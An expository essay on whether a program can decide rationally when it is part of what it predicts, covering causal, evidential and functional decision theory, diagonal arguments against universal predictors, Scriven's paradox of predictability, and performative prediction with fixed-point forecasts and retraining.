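# Can a program that predicts other programs make rational decisions when it is part of what it predicts?

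## What it means for a program to predict and to decide

A predictor is a program that takes a description of a situation or of another program and forecasts what will happen. An agent is a program that outputs an action, and its builder judges it by the resulting payoff. Most agents contain a predictor, because choosing well depends on working out what each choice would lead to. This causes little trouble when the agent forecasts something like the weather, but a good deal when it forecasts another program that makes or reads forecasts. Logicians, game theorists, decision theorists and learning theorists have each worked on part of this problem.

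Suppose a predictor has to output the probability p that another program, the responder, will cooperate in a joint task. The responder reads p before it acts, then cooperates if p is at least 0.5 and defects otherwise. The predictor has records of many similar programs, 70% of which cooperated, so it outputs 0.7. The responder then cooperates, as it would on every run with that input, so the correct probability was 1. An output of 1 would have been correct, but so would an output of 0, because it would have made the responder defect. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine which of the two the predictor should output, and if anyone cares whether the responder cooperates, the output is already a kind of decision. If the inequality is reversed, the responder becomes a contrarian program, one that does the opposite of what it reads, and no value of p is correct.

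### From a forecast to a choice

The standard way to turn a predictor into an agent is to forecast what would follow from each available action and then take the action with the best forecast. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes this as a procedure. For each action, the agent copies its model of the world and alters the copy to represent the world in which it takes that action. It computes a value from each altered copy, called a "hypothetical", and outputs the action with the highest value.

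The value is normally an expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own payoff, and the expected utility of an action a is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and P(o if a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 in either weather, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry without it has utility 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the utilities are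 instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry without it, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Anyone who builds an agent this way therefore has to give it numerical utilities and not just a ranking of outcomes.

The recipe also requires a separate forecast for each action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, and concludes that he should not study. His mistake is to use the same forecast of the exam for both actions, even though studying raises his chance of passing.

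The walker needs only a single forecast of rain, because nothing the walker does or predicts affects the weather. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this kind of decision-maker to someone playing a video game. The player is outside the game and can treat it as a function from button presses to results, so choosing well means finding the button presses that give the best result. Demski and Garrabrant are interested in an agent that is part of the environment it acts on. That agent has no such function, because its choice is itself a fact about the environment.

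### Three loops that break the recipe

The recipe can fail when the forecast changes the event. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term both for forecasts that make themselves come true and for forecasts that make themselves wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. A video service that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers there and fills it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) adds economic forecasts, which move market prices, and election forecasts, which affect turnout.

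The reaction function f gives the true probability f(p) of the event once the predictor has announced p. For the responder above, f(p) is 1 when p is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Now suppose that drivers avoid a road more when the announced probability of a jam is higher, so that it jams with probability f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. A forecasting service that has watched the road only on days without a warning will measure 0.8. If it announces 0.8, the road jams with probability 0.32, and an agent that trusted the forecast and took a long detour has probably wasted its time. If the service announces 0.5, the road jams with probability 0.5. A forecast p with f(p) = p is called self-consistent, or a fixed point. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines a fixed point in terms of the forecaster's beliefs, as a prediction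 that still matches them after the forecaster has made it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner credit the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani with distinguishing, in 1954, private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can. But an agent that acts on a private forecast may reveal it through the action, so keeping the forecast private may not avoid these problems. If thousands of cars run the same navigation program, their forecasts affect traffic whether or not anyone publishes them.

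The recipe can also fail because another program is predicting the program that uses it. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Any payoffs in the same order would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) requires only that defecting alone pays more than mutual cooperation, which pays more than mutual defection, which pays more than cooperating alone. These numbers are conventional. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) takes them from political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament between programs playing the game repeatedly, and *Strategic Intelligence in Large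 Language Models* (2025) uses them as the "classic" matrix. With these numbers, two players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 each per round, less than the 3 they would each get by cooperating.

We can apply the recipe to this table. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q whatever q is, so an agent that treats q as a fixed number defects. If both players are such agents, each gets 1. Mutual defection is this game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

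Now suppose the other player is a program that predicts this agent's move, is right nine times in ten, and plays the move it predicted. If the agent cooperates, it gets 3 with probability 0.9, for an average of 2.7. If it defects, it gets 5 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9, for an average of 1.4. Cooperating has the higher average against this opponent as long as the program's accuracy is above 5/7, or about 71%. It is disputed whether the calculation in the previous paragraph went wrong, but if it did, the mistake was using the same q for both actions. The agent also faces a more practical problem, because predicting the other program may require predicting what that program predicts about the agent. If each predicts by running the other, neither run ever finishes.

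Finally, an agent may forecast its own choice. Suppose the umbrella program has an accurate description of itself and works out, before choosing, that it is certain to take the umbrella. To compare its options, it still needs a forecast for leaving the umbrella behind. The usual definition of a conditional probability gives P(wet given leave) = P(wet and leave) / P(leave), and since P(leave) is zero, this is 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, where an agent that knows which bill it will take has trouble even stating what would happen if it took the other. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, whose objection appears in the encyclopedia's entry on expected utility, hold that a decision-maker should not assign probabilities to the acts it is still deliberating about. This is an attractive design rule, but it is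 hard to follow because if the environment contains a copy of the agent, or a program that has predicted it, a good forecast of the environment includes a forecast of the agent.

### How a program can refer to its own code

A program can have a complete description of itself without needing an endless series of descriptions within descriptions. This follows from Kleene's recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. For any computable procedure that takes a program's text as one of its inputs, the theorem guarantees a program that behaves exactly as the procedure does when that input is the program's own text.

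The trick is easiest to see in English. Consider the instruction:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole of it, quotation marks included. The part in quotation marks is data and the part before it is code, and the code uses the data twice, once as plain text and once as a quotation. Programs that print their own source in this way are called quines, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. The same construction lets a program hold its own source in memory and use it in other ways, such as passing it to a predictor. So forbidding programs to open their own source files does not prevent self-reference. Demski and Garrabrant use the same method to write an agent and its environment as two programs that refer to each other.

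A program can have its own source code without having worked out what that code will do. Yudkowsky and Soares call the self-reference in their theory harmless for this reason. Their agent's model contains a variable for the agent's output, and the agent can reason about that variable without knowing its value. The difficulty comes when the agent tries to compute the value before it chooses. If it runs its own code in full, the inner run reaches the same line and starts another run, so the agent never gets an answer. If it finds a shortcut and gets the answer early, it runs into the 0/0 problem again.

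### Three readings of "if the agent does this"

The formula for expected utility left P(o if a) open, and the main theories of rational choice differ over how to fill it in.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the action. The agent picks the action it would most prefer to learn it had taken.

An agent using causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action only by its effects, ignoring what the action is evidence for. The agent changes the action in its model, updates everything the action causally affects, and leaves the rest as it was. It then picks the action with the best effects.

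Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) treats an agent's choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function. Other systems may also be computing that function, such as a copy of the agent or a predictor with an accurate model of it. The agent picks the output that would be best if all of these systems produced it.

The three theories give the same answer for the umbrella, and Yudkowsky and Soares show that they agree whenever the agent's action is correlated only with things the action causes. They disagree in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy in another room. Under EDT, cooperating is good evidence that the copy cooperates, so the agent expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates. Under CDT, the agent's move has no effect on the copy's, so the agent defects and gets 1. Under FDT, the agent cooperates because the two moves are outputs of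 the same function. Philosophers debate the same disagreement in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has either put money in a box or left it empty, depending on its forecast of the agent's choice.

The theories also differ in what an agent's builder must supply. EDT needs only a probability distribution, although it can't evaluate actions of probability zero. CDT also needs a map of causes, and there are established methods for getting one from observation and experiment. FDT needs a map of how the output of one computation bears on others, including what would follow if a function gave an output that it does not give. Yudkowsky and Soares had no general method for constructing that map, and they described this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. I think this is a serious drawback for a builder, even if FDT gives the right answers once the map is available.

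### What a finished design has to do

There are four tests that a decision-maker built out of a predictor should pass.

1. It always answers. Whatever legal input it gets, including its own source code, it stops and outputs something. Two programs that forecast by running each other fail here.

2. Its forecasts are correct when acted on. The time to check a forecast is after the predictor has announced it and the agent has used it, so 0.8 fails for the road above and 0.5 passes. The responder shows that more than one forecast can pass.

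3. Its choices are good by its own payoff. This does not follow from correct forecasts: two programs that each forecast defection and then defect are both right, and each gets 1 where 3 was possible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a similar distinction for trained models. A model can be the best one for the data that its own deployment produces, while a different model would have done better on the data that it would have produced. The payoff earned is the natural thing to measure, though many causal decision theorists would object that some situations simply reward irrational agents.

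4. It copes with other programs of its kind. An agent can do well against the weather, or against opponents that never react to it, and still fail when it meets a copy of itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, coping would mean getting 3 against a copy without getting 0 against a program that always defects.

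## Checking whether a correct prediction is possible

No predictor can answer for every program it might be given and always be right. The proof is short enough to write out as code.

Suppose somebody supplies a program called `predict`. It takes the source code and input of any program that outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and it always stops and returns the correct output. Then anyone can write this:

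```
contrarian(x):
    me = my own source code
    forecast = predict(me, x)
    if forecast is "cooperate":
        return "defect"
    else:
        return "cooperate"
```

The contradiction takes four steps.

1. `contrarian` is an ordinary program. A programmer can paste the code of `predict` into it, and Kleene's recursion theorem provides the line that fetches its own source.
2. It always stops, because `predict` always stops and the remaining lines only compare two words and return one.
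3. It therefore has a definite output for each x, and `predict` must return that output.
4. If `predict` returns "cooperate", `contrarian` returns "defect", and if `predict` returns "defect", `contrarian` returns "cooperate". Either way `predict` is wrong, which contradicts the assumption.

Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after the method Georg Cantor used to show that no list contains every real number. The proof doesn't depend on how `predict` works or how much data it has, so it also applies to better predictors.

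It is easy to write a predictor that meets one half of the requirement, either always answering or never being wrong. A program that prints "cooperate" for every target always answers. A program that forecasts by running its target is never wrong, because it answers only after the target has. If this simulator is run on a contrarian built around it, each runs the other and neither finishes, so the simulator avoids error by giving no forecast.

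If we replace the two outputs with "stops" and "runs forever", the same construction proves Alan Turing's 1936 result that the halting problem is unsolvable. No program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop on that input. Anyone who could solve the halting problem could also predict outputs, by first checking that the target stops and then running it to see what it returns.

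The contrarian above is built to make one particular predictor wrong. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Rubinstein (1998) describes a single program that does this to every predictor. The program reads the predictor's source code, runs the predictor on the program's own source code, and outputs something different from the prediction, so any predictor that gives an answer about this program is wrong.

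### Who can predict whom when time is short

Real programs have deadlines. Suppose `predict` has to answer within t steps. The contrarian can then include the limit:

```
contrarian_t(x):
    me = my own source code
    run predict(me, x) for at most t steps
    if it has returned "cooperate":
        return "defect"
    else:
        return "cooperate"
```

Running `contrarian_t` takes t steps, plus a few for the comparison and some overhead for running one program inside another. Suppose t is 1,000 and the total is 1,100. `predict` is wrong about `contrarian_t` whenever it answers within 1,000 steps. But a different predictor with 1,500 steps can run `contrarian_t` to the end and report what it does. A contrarian that makes this second predictor wrong needs somewhat more than 1,500 steps, and a predictor with even more steps can predict that contrarian correctly.

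This reasoning is behind the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that programs with more time can solve problems that programs with substantially less time cannot. Aaronson (2013) explains in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that, on inputs of length n, a program with about n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n^2 steps, but no program can do this in significantly fewer than n^2. So one agent needs only slightly more computing power than another to predict it. These results describe how running time grows on very long inputs, and for two actual programs, simulation could easily multiply the running time by two or ten. A predictor may also find a shortcut for a particular target, though no shortcut works for every target.

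If two programs each have to work out what the other will do, the one with more computing time has the advantage, and they can't both have more. Speed stops mattering if someone tells the contrarian the forecast, because it can reverse the forecast with one comparison, even if the predictor took a year to compute it. Much of the philosophical argument about prediction depends on whether the target receives the forecast or has to recompute it.

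### The paradox of predictability

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, made the argument about people. He imagined a predictor who tries to infer someone's choice from a body of information, under three conditions. The chooser is rational and can take any of at least two options. The chooser cares more about falsifying the forecast than about which option they take. The chooser also knows what information the predictor has and can work out its consequences before the choice is due.

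Suppose the information correctly implies that the chooser will take option A. The chooser draws the same inference, sees that the predictor expects A, and takes something else. So the information implies either a false forecast or no forecast. Scriven concluded that some behavior is unpredictable in principle even if physics is deterministic. He extended this to computers, because a motive to defy predictions is easy to program. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help the predictor, since the chooser can work it out without being told.

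In Scriven's formula for the motive, the chooser gets a bonus u from taking an option that the predictor did not forecast, and is contrarian if u is larger than the difference in value between the best and worst options. Suppose a driver has two routes, worth 8 and 5, and the predictor forecasts the better one. With a bonus of 4, the driver takes the worse route, because it is now worth 9, and the forecast is wrong. With a bonus of 2, the worse route is worth only 7, so the driver takes the better one and the forecast is right.

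Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's proof relies on a hidden premise, that the predictor and the chooser can both have enough time to finish their calculations. The predictor's failure means something only if it had time to finish calculating, and the failure happens only if the chooser has time to repeat that calculation. But the time each needs depends on how much calculation the other does. For any given chooser, some predictor could finish, and for any given predictor, some chooser could finish. It doesn't follow that there is a pair in which both finish against each other. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe such a pair exists, and took Scriven's conclusion as a reason to reject the premise.

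The time-limited contrarian supports them. The predictor fails with 1,000 steps but succeeds with 1,500, because the contrarian runs out of time to copy it. They also considered a chooser who postpones the choice for as long as the calculation takes. If the predictor can do the same, neither ever stops, which is also what happens when the simulator tries to predict its contrarian. Rubinstein's all-purpose program defeats every predictor that answers, but against some predictors it too runs forever without making a choice.

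Lewis and Richardson also considered a fix in which the predictor works out its forecast and then reverses it. This doesn't help, because the chooser copies the final forecast, however many times the predictor has reversed it.

Their objection seems right for forecasts that the target has to recompute, which is the case Scriven's proof was about, but it doesn't help a predictor that has to announce its forecast. For that case the puzzle reduces to an equation. If P is the forecast, 0 or 1, and f(P) is the action that follows it, the predictor needs P = f(P), a self-consistent forecast restricted to definite answers. A contrarian has f(P) = not-P, so the equation has no solution. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) compares this equation with one in *Free will in a mechanistic universe?* (Landsberg and Evans, 1970), a criticism of Donald MacKay's theory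 of free will. Landsberg and Evans pointed out that a contrarian doesn't need free will and can be a computer that outputs 1 if and only if it receives 0.

Most possible rules f have a solution, so Rummens and Cuypers seem too pessimistic when they suggest that equations of this kind will generally have none. With two possible forecasts there are four rules: always 0, always 1, do as forecast, and do the opposite. Only the last has no solution. With k options, the share of rules without one is (1 − 1/k)^k, which is 1/4 for two options, 8/27 for three, and approaches about 37% as k grows. This count doesn't measure how often each rule occurs in practice, but it suggests that a builder should check for a solution before giving up.

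Their account of why the predictor fails is more convincing. Suppose the predictor outputs 0 by default whenever it can't find a solution. Anyone who knows this can work out that the contrarian will output 1, and the predictor can compute this too. But it can't output 1, because that would make the contrarian output 0. So the predictor may have all the information it needs and lack only a way to state the result without changing it. The information does imply the right answer, contrary to what Scriven concluded, and an observer can use it to predict correctly if the forecast never reaches the contrarian.

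Rummens and Cuypers also say that calculation speed is irrelevant to the paradox, provided the forecast is due at a fixed time before the action, so that the target always has time to react. This is correct when somebody reveals the forecast to the target. But when the target has to recompute the forecast, Rummens and Cuypers need to stipulate that the target calculates faster than the predictor. Lewis and Richardson had already accepted that any given predictor could meet such a target, so the two pairs disagree less than they seem to.

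*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with two lights that flashes red when fed the forecast "green", and green when fed "red". Such a box is easy to build in a deterministic world, but it seems to conflict with Pierre-Simon Laplace's claim that an intelligence with complete knowledge of the present could predict the entire future. Ismael answers that nothing inside the universe can have complete knowledge of it, because facts that affect the future may be too far away for any signal to have arrived yet. Ismael also argues that the forecast is itself one of the causes of the flash, so the predictor would have to predict its own forecast before making it.

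The point about missing knowledge matters less for software, because a builder can give a predictor the target's full source code and every input. The point about causes still applies in full. Ismael notes that nobody has trouble predicting the box when someone else supplies the forecast it reads. In *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, Syrakos (2024) draws the modest conclusion that one cannot predict something while acting to disprove one's own prediction. This is good news for engineers, because the problem then lies in the connection between the forecast and the target, which they can often change.

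### The argument against perfectly rational players

Game theory usually assumes rational players. On one demanding reading, a rational player works out what any opponent will do and makes the best reply. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, asked whether a machine could do this. He modeled players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, and let them exchange source code before playing. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) quotes him as saying that rational behavior should include "the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". The diagonal argument then applies, because a player who must cope with every opponent must also cope with contrarians. Binmore concluded that no machine is perfectly rational in this sense.

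In 1990, the economist Luca Anderlini modeled the players of a one-shot game as Turing machines that receive all the relevant information as input. Anderlini proved that no machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, even when the only opponents are machines that optimize their own payoffs. Anderlini interpreted this to mean that a machine can't always decide whether the other player is rational.

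Rubinstein, who credits Binmore and Anderlini with many of these ideas, shows that the answer depends on the game and on what happens when a program never finishes. He gives each player a default action for that case. In one game, two players choose between a and b, and both want to match, but each prefers a different match. If the default is b for both, a player can always make the best reply by running the opponent's program and copying its move. If the run never ends, both players default to b, which is the best reply to b.

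The next game is less forgiving. The row player's payoff comes first, and the default is again b for both.

| | Column a | Column b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row a | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row b | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row c | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

The row player's best reply is a against a, and c against b. The default b is never a best reply, so the row player's program must always stop if it is to always make the best reply. The column player's program can then run it and play b when row will play a, and a when row will play c. Row gets 1 instead of 2 in the first case, and 0 instead of 3 in the second. Rubinstein finds that if the default actions form a Nash equilibrium, each player has a program that always makes the best reply. The Prisoner's Dilemma is even simpler, because a program that always defects makes the best reply to any fixed move.

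The example is weakened by the fact that the contrarian lowers its own payoff. When row plays a, column gets 2 by defying the prediction and would have got 3 by playing a. An opponent that only cared about its own payoff wouldn't do this, so the example shows the problem with requiring a best reply to every possible program, including those that act against their own interests. Anderlini's result is harder to dismiss because it applies to opponents that optimize.

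In *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (1992), Canning asked when a program can be rational. He assumed two players whose computable algorithms are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. Rational play is possible, and leads to a Nash equilibrium, if the games belong to a natural class of solvable games and the opponents also use rational algorithms. It is also possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but each domain needs its own algorithm, and no algorithm is rational on all of them. Repeated games add a further difficulty. In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996), Nachbar and Zame showed that some computable strategies have no computable best reply, even in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. This obstacle is separate from the limits on learning what a rational opponent will do.

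Canning's result is the most useful of these for someone building such a program, because it replaces "is this program rational?" with "which games and opponents is it for?" Rubinstein doubts that the impossibility proofs matter much for the study of limited rationality, and thinks ordinary limits on time, program size and observation cause the more interesting difficulties. That seems right for most applications, except those where an adversary can read the code.

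### Telling a contrarian case from an ordinary one

The diagonal argument produces a program that a given predictor gets wrong, but that predictor may still be right about nearly every program anyone cares about. A program that returns "cooperate" on every input is trivial to predict, and programmers can often prove that a particular program stops. A predictor can also answer "don't know" in difficult cases and be right about the rest, which works as long as the agent using it has a sensible default action.

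Even a contrarian can be predicted if it doesn't see the prediction before it chooses. In Aaronson's example, Alice predicts Bob's choice and puts the prediction in a sealed envelope, which Bob opens only after choosing. She could instead send him a cryptographic commitment, an encoded message that he can't read until she releases a key and that she can't alter in the meantime. Either method lets Alice prove afterwards that she predicted correctly, without showing Bob a prediction he could defy. This works only if Bob can't reproduce the prediction himself. If Alice uses a public program on public data and Bob has a faster computer, he can compute her prediction before he chooses. Alice therefore also needs a private input or more computing power than Bob.

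Three questions help to decide whether a real case is contrarian.

1. **Does the forecast reach the program?** Announcing it is only one route. Scriven describes an insurer who rejects a driver's application after seeing a bad accident record. The driver infers that the insurer expects another crash and drives more carefully. So a builder should also look at what the agent does with its forecast, and at whether the target could recompute it.

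2. **Can the program afford to use it?** If the forecast arrives as an input before the target acts, the answer is nearly always yes. If the target has to recompute it, compare the two computing budgets and the time left before the action. A target that runs out of time has to fall back on some default, which the predictor can forecast.

3. **Does it gain by defying it?** For an agent with known payoffs, Scriven's comparison between the bonus for surprise and the gap between the options gives an answer. For a deterministic program with two outputs and no memory between runs, it is enough to run it twice on otherwise identical inputs, once with each forecast. If it does the opposite both times, no definite forecast will be correct. If it does as forecast even once, that forecast works. A program may also defy forecasts with nothing to gain, simply because someone wrote it that way, so the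 two runs are better evidence than an argument about its incentives.

A case is contrarian only if all three answers are yes. A poker program may well face a contrarian case if its opponent can read its code and its cards, since the opponent profits from every correct guess about what the program expects. A program that forecasts rain to decide whether to take an umbrella doesn't face one, because its forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. The drivers who avoid a road when they hear that it will jam are contrarian if the service can only announce "jam" or "no jam", but not if it can announce a probability.

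## Finding a forecast that stays true once it is announced

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people who believe a forecast react to it and so make it wrong. One of his examples was Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Moriarty by train. If Holmes rides to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work this out too, which gives Holmes a reason to ride to Dover after all, and so on without end. Holmes has only two stations to choose from, but an economic forecaster usually announces a number and can shift it a little to allow for the reaction.

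Two papers from 1954 showed that there is often a forecast that stays true once it is announced. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied a commodity market in which the announced price changes what suppliers expect, and therefore the actual price. Herbert Simon studied election polls that influence voters. According to Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, both papers show that a correct public forecast exists if the reaction function, which gives the actual outcome for each announced forecast, is continuous and its values are bounded.

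The proof is short for a single probability. Let f(p) be the probability of the event once the forecast p is announced, where f is a continuous function from [0, 1] to [0, 1]. Let g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the forecast turns out too low. Since f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0. Because g is continuous, it must equal zero for some p in [0, 1], and for that forecast f(p) = p.

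The proof also suggests a search method, bisection. The forecaster first tries p = 0.5. If the event then has a probability above 0.5, some self-consistent forecast lies between 0.5 and 1, and if the probability is below 0.5, one lies between 0 and 0.5. Each further trial halves the interval, so ten trials narrow it to a width of about 0.001. The search is quick if the forecaster can compute f. If it instead has to announce each p and count how often the event happens, each trial takes about 2,500 observations to measure a probability near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.01.

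When a forecaster announces several numbers at once, such as the probability of a jam on every road in a city, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem can show that some forecast stays true once it is announced. Let K be a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set in n-dimensional space, where convex means that the straight line between any two points of K stays inside K. The theorem states that every continuous function f from K to K has at least one point x with f(x) = x. The lists of n probabilities form such a set. The theorem gives no quick way to find x, and simple bisection doesn't work for more than one number, because a point divides a line into two sides but doesn't divide a plane.

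Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events are those of private prediction, where the forecast is not announced. More than thirty years later, Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct alternative. However, Jordan (1980), in *On the Predictability of Economic Events*, found that in a model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even for an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

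### Four reaction functions

The obvious way to look for a self-consistent forecast is to announce a probability, see how often the event happens, announce that frequency next, and repeat. Whether this works depends on f.

| Reaction function | Self-consistent forecasts | Successive announcements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p | 0.5625 | 0.9, 0.36, 0.684, 0.490, 0.606, ... |
| f(p) = 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, ... |
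| f(p) = 3p² − 2p³ | 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.4, 0.352, 0.284, 0.197, 0.101, ... |
| f(p) = 1 if p < 0.5, otherwise 0 | none | 0.2, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... |

If the road that jammed with probability 0.8 − 0.6p were busier, it might jam with probability 0.9 − 0.6p. Setting p = 0.9 − 0.6p gives 1.6p = 0.9, so p = 0.5625. Each correction multiplies the remaining error by −0.6, so the announcements overshoot by less each time. Starting from 0.9, twelve corrections bring the forecast within 0.001 of the right value.

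This calculation assumes that the forecaster knows how many drivers believe it. If only half of them do, the reaction is 0.9 − 0.3p and the self-consistent forecast is about 0.69. A service that announced 0.5625 anyway would see jams 73% of the time. Palacio-Vera criticizes Grunberg and Modigliani on this point, because their forecaster needs to know the whole reaction function, including how far the public trusts the forecast. Repeated correction avoids the problem here, since the service can start from the 73% it observed and keep correcting. In Palacio-Vera's own model, if enough people are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it.

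With f(p) = 1 − p, the correct forecast is 0.5, but repeated correction doesn't reach it because each correction reverses the error without shrinking it. The forecaster can fix this by taking smaller steps. For example, if it moves only halfway from 0.2 towards the observed 0.8, it reaches 0.5 in one step. In general, if f is a straight line with slope m and the forecaster moves a fraction s of the way each time, each step multiplies the error by 1 − s + sm, so the steeper the downward slope, the smaller the steps must be for the error to shrink.

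The cubic function describes a bank that fails if at least two of its three large depositors withdraw. Suppose each depositor independently withdraws with probability p, the announced probability of failure. The chance that at least two withdraw is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which equals 3p² − 2p³. The forecast 0.5 is correct, but the slope there is 1.5, so a small error grows by about half at each correction. Repeated corrections move a forecast of 0.4 towards 0 and a forecast of 0.6 towards 1, and smaller steps only slow this down. The forecasts 0, 0.5 and 1 are all accurate once announced, so which one a forecaster announces depends on what it is rewarded for besides accuracy.

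### A responder that jumps

The last function in the table, a contrarian, is bounded but violates the continuity assumption. It jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5, so f(p) never equals p. Bisection converges to 0.5 but never finds a correct forecast.

The forecaster can repair this by adding a little randomness. Suppose it picks a center c and announces a number drawn uniformly from the range c − 0.01 to c + 0.01. The event happens whenever the announced number is below 0.5. As c rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the probability of the event falls steadily from 1 to 0. This probability is a continuous function of c, although f still jumps, so the earlier proof applies. At c = 0.5, the average forecast is 0.5 and the event happens half the time.

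The contrarian still defies every announcement, so the event always happens after a forecast below 0.5 and never after one above it. To someone who rounds to one decimal place, the forecasts read as 0.5 and are right on average, but someone who reads the third decimal place can predict the event perfectly. A different repair is to have the responder toss a coin when it reads exactly 0.5, which makes 0.5 correct every time. Reflective oracles use randomness in a similar way to let programs predict each other.

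Even if f jumps, some forecast is off by no more than the largest jump. One objection to Simon's proof is that it treats votes as continuous when they come in whole numbers. But if 1,000 voters all change their minds at different values of the announced vote share, f never jumps by more than 0.001, so some forecast is within 0.001 of the result. The contrarian is hard to forecast because one decision moves the probability from 1 to 0.

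### Retraining a model until it stops changing

A machine-learning model makes forecasts for many different cases from one set of parameters, θ. In 2020 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, generalized the problem to such models. Because people react to the forecasts, each model θ produces data with its own distribution D(θ). A loss function scores the model's errors on those data. The four researchers defined two things a developer might want:

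- A model is **performatively stable** if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that this model produces.
- A model is **performatively optimal** if its average loss on its own data is at least as low as every other model's average loss on the data that the other model would produce.

Developers often retrain a model on the data its last version produced, deploy the result, and repeat. A model is stable if this procedure leaves it unchanged. For a single forecast scored by squared error, retraining is the same as the repeated correction in the table, because the event has probability f(p) once p is announced, and f(p) is then the forecast with the lowest expected squared error.

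Hardt, Mendler-Dünner and their co-authors proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if ρ = Lβ/γ is below 1. Here L measures how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit, β how fast the gradient of the loss can change, and γ how strongly the loss curves upwards. For a single forecast with squared error, β/γ is 1 and L is the steepest slope of f, so the slope must stay below 1 in size. The road example meets this condition because its slope is 0.6 in size. The function 1 − p does not, because its slope is −1, and retraining on it goes back and forth forever.

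Even when retraining reaches a stable model, that model may not have the lowest loss. The 2020 paper shows this with a biased coin. To take specific numbers, suppose a feature X is 1 or −1, the model forecasts 0.5 + θX, and the event then happens with probability 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2θX. With θ = 0.25, the model forecasts 0.75 when X is 1, which matches the true probability. This model is stable and has an average squared error of 0.1875. With θ = 1/3, the model forecasts 0.833 when X is 1 and the true probability is only 0.767, but the average squared error falls to 0.1833, the lowest possible. The exaggerated forecast makes the outcome more certain, which lowers the error by more than the forecast's inaccuracy raises it.

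When the loss is strongly curved, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to L, so the difference hardly matters when people react weakly but can be large when they react strongly. In the bank example, forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 are all stable, but the expected squared error is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and zero for forecasts of 0 and 1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) therefore proposed directly minimizing the loss on the data that the model itself gives rise to, and identified conditions under which this problem is convex, so that standard methods can solve it.

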